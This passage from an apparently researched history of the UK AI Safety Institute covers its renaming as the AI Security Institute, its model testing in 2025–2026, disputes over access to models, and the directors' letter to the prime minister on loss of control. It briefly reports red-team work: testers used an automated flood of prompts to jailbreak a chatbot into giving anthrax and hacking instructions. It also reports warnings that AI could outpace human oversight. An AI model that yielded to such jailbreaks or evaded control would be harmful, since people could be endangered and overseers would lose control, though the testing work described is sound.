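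It was not clear how much power the law would give the institute. An Act could make it permanent without giving it a right to see any models. The government's reply to the MPs, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 10 January 2025, suggested such an outcome. *Governance of AI*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that ministers said the statute would strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration with AI developers". They were still working on agreements for access before and after release. Any compulsion would have to come from the separate rules for companies. In mid-January TIME found no sign of those rules in Parliament. Ministers promised them again on 3 February, along with a stronger role for the institute, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

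### Partners and imitators

Britain's agreement with the United States, signed on 1 April 2024, was the institute's first big step abroad. As Donelan summarised it in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two countries agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and let staff move between their institutes. They initially planned at least one joint exercise on a public model. The tests of Claude and o1 went further because neither model had been released yet.

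The two institutes were unequal partners. TIME put the British institute's funding at about ten times the American one's. The American institute also used British software for the Claude test, rebuilding its 40 cyber challenges to run on agents based on Inspect.

The institute also provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which the countries at Bletchley had commissioned. Yoshua Bengio chaired the writing group, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part. The report followed the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change by summarising existing research and describing where scientists disagreed, without recommending policies. An interim version came out in May 2024. The final report followed on 29 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

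At the signing in April, Raimondo predicted a global network of government-backed scientific bodies. Canada agreed on a partnership with Britain in May, and Hogarth wrote that month that he wanted a network of safety institutes to divide up the work of testing and spare companies from dealing with each country separately. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that Britain had been the first to establish an AI Safety Institute, but "we were not the last". By then there were ten "AISI equivalents", as they called them, in an International Network that was to hold its first meeting the following week. "Equivalents" was a loose term, and Raimondo had expected the network to include other types of scientific organisation as well.

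## The AI Security Institute since February 2025

### The announcement in Munich

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. An international AI summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit, had ended a few days earlier.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name was to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology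 Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Ten days later, Kyle gave a longer explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that over the previous 18 months models had steadily improved in the capabilities that matter most for national security, and that Britain could not take the opportunities of AI without reducing its risks. He also said the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", though he cited no evidence of what the public expected. The letter gave the institute a new instruction to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This meant testing Chinese models as well as American ones, and models anyone can download as well as those companies keep on their own servers.

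### What changed in substance

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start.

The four areas of testing in the 2023 policy paper make it possible to check this.

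| Area in the 2023 remit | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, such as cybercrime and weapons | Kept, with a new team for criminal misuse |
| Harm to society, such as bias and manipulation | Bias dropped; research on manipulation continued |
| Strength of safeguards | Kept |
| Abilities that might let a system escape human control | Kept |

The institute clearly dropped bias from its work. Kyle told Onwurah that it would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Sunak had promised tests for bias and the taskforce had run one, so "always" was wrong, though the institute's first published results had already left bias out. Kyle wrote that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are fit to use). As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models for bias.

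The mention of freedom of speech is odd because it was not one of the four areas. Ministers may have been thinking of misinformation, which Sunak had also named.

Kyle did keep loss of control among the institute's concerns, though it seems the danger furthest from ordinary security work. He cited the International AI Safety Report, the study led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. In the 2023 policy paper, "AI security" had meant only the protection of AI systems against attack. By that definition, a chatbot that teaches a novice to make a weapon is a safety problem, and most of the institute's work would fall outside its new name. Kyle used "security" to mean national security and protection against crime, and stretched it to cover loss of control as well.

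### Critics, and Washington's dislike of "safety"

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, objected to the new defence work. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems before they were ready. She argued that frontier models have their own security vulnerabilities, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model's training set. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

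The press release that announced the new name had also announced such a partnership, an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help scientific research. A different unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated the agreement, and nothing suggests that it affected any test. Still, the minister responsible for the institute was now seeking deals with the companies whose models the institute examined, and he said he wanted more such deals.

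Some commentators in the press interpreted the new name as a gesture towards Washington. At the Paris summit JD Vance, the US vice president, had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. The timing fits this interpretation, as do the reference to freedom of speech, a favourite theme of the Trump administration, and Kyle's remark to Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously". But the institute had been concentrating on weapons and hacking since at least May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. American politics probably influenced the choice and timing of the new name more than the institute's work.

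The US Commerce Department also dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. After the change, neither of the two bodies that could claim to have been the first AI Safety Institute still used that name. The international network dropped the word in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Not everyone uses the new name. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) calls the network's next gathering a meeting of "AI Security Institutes".

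### Testing in 2025 and 2026

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of tests. By then, models could complete about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Some safeguards had also improved. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

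The institute's staff did find a way round both. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its reporter watched four of them try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

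Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that the companies try to fix what his testers find and report back. His account is some evidence that the tests make models safer, although he runs them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

The institute's best-known evaluation, in April 2026, was of Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic had announced the model but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had tested before, as techUK's *Government issues open letter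 to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported.

One of the institute's tests that spring was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. In the 2024 tests of Claude, every model had failed the challenges graded for practitioners and above. The two kinds of test differ, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of progress, but a long attack is harder in one respect, because the model has to keep track of its task across many steps.

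The Mythos evaluation considerably raised the institute's standing. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told Reuters that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, and she planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

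Following Kyle's instruction to test open models, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models from the leading developers. The open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If this gap holds, any hacking ability the institute finds in a new closed model is likely to appear within about half a year in a model that people can download and strip of its safeguards. One advantage for testers is that they don't need anyone's permission to test an open model once it is released.

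The institute still studied some harms to society. It ran large experiments on chatbot persuasion, published in *Science*, and found that chatbots can shift political opinions. That is hard to call a security risk in the sense of crime or weapons, and it belongs to the same part of the 2023 remit as bias.

### Staff and money

By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times; the institute says on its website that it has over 100 technical staff. Employees came from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Staff below the senior leaders earned up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars.

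The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million but did not state the period it covered, so it is hard to compare with the roughly $10 million that CAISI was to receive in 2026, though the British institute was still much better funded. In November 2026 the government announced that the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute will get only some of that, and the government did not say how much.

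The institute's leadership changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. At the end of September, Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

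### Still no law

There is no sign that ministers have given the institute the statutory footing that Labour planned, and events in July 2026 suggest it has little protection without one. Andy Burnham, who had just replaced Starmer as prime minister, broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) covers the transfer in one sentence. The move may well have brought the institute closer to power, but a prime minister could also shrink or close it in the same way.

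An Act could also have set out the institute's duties to Parliament. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. The date then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

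Access to models, which still depended on the companies' goodwill, became a more serious problem. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners saw them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined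 to submit a model.

The White House reversed its position after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a Telegraph report, described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. On 12 October the British government confirmed that the institute was evaluating the newest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

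The institute's weakness in 2023 was that a company could refuse it access. Now a foreign government could refuse on the company's behalf, and Sunak's "privileged access" had lapsed for more than two weeks while Britain could only ask for it to be restored.

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that this is the time for the binding rules in Labour's 2024 manifesto. In his view, the case for them had relied on what AI might one day do, and Mythos had since done it. A legal right to inspect models would certainly stop a developer from refusing for its own convenience. It would have been less useful in September, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and a British order to hand over a model would have forced them to defy either the British government or the White House. I expect most companies in that position would side with their own government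 or delay the British release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could give the institute power to compel access, but they focus on making it less dependent on access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow, with its Inspect software as the common standard, and research ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. These are sensible precautions, but other organisations can do much of that work, whereas very few get to examine a model like Mythos before its release.

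Ministers have left open whether to legislate. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He was considering using a cyber security bill already before Parliament to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The measures did not include a right to inspect models.

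### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk of losing control of AI. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. Byrne, whose question he was answering, posted the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the passages it reproduces, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain whether AI could go on to build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

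The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also attributed to the letter the statement that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those words are Burnham's own, and they are more confident than anything he quoted from the directors.

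The letter's subject is the best evidence that Kyle's renaming left most of the institute's old remit unchanged. Twenty-one months after "safety" was dropped from the name, the institute's directors were warning the prime minister about a danger that could arise without criminals or hostile states.

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. For now this remained a request. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes him as asking the companies to be transparent and "offering" them the institute's help with evaluation.

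Sunak was still making his original argument. He told The New York Times in May that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but by then he had become a senior adviser to one of them, Anthropic. The government's appointments watchdog had issued an *Advice Letter* on the role. The institute still claims to be first, in the more careful form. In October 2026 its website described it as "the first state-backed organisation" dedicated to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", a broader goal than the one in the 2023 policy paper.

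Burnham did not repeat that claim to the committee. He gave "credit to Rishi Sunak, to be honest" for establishing the institute and called it "a global asset".
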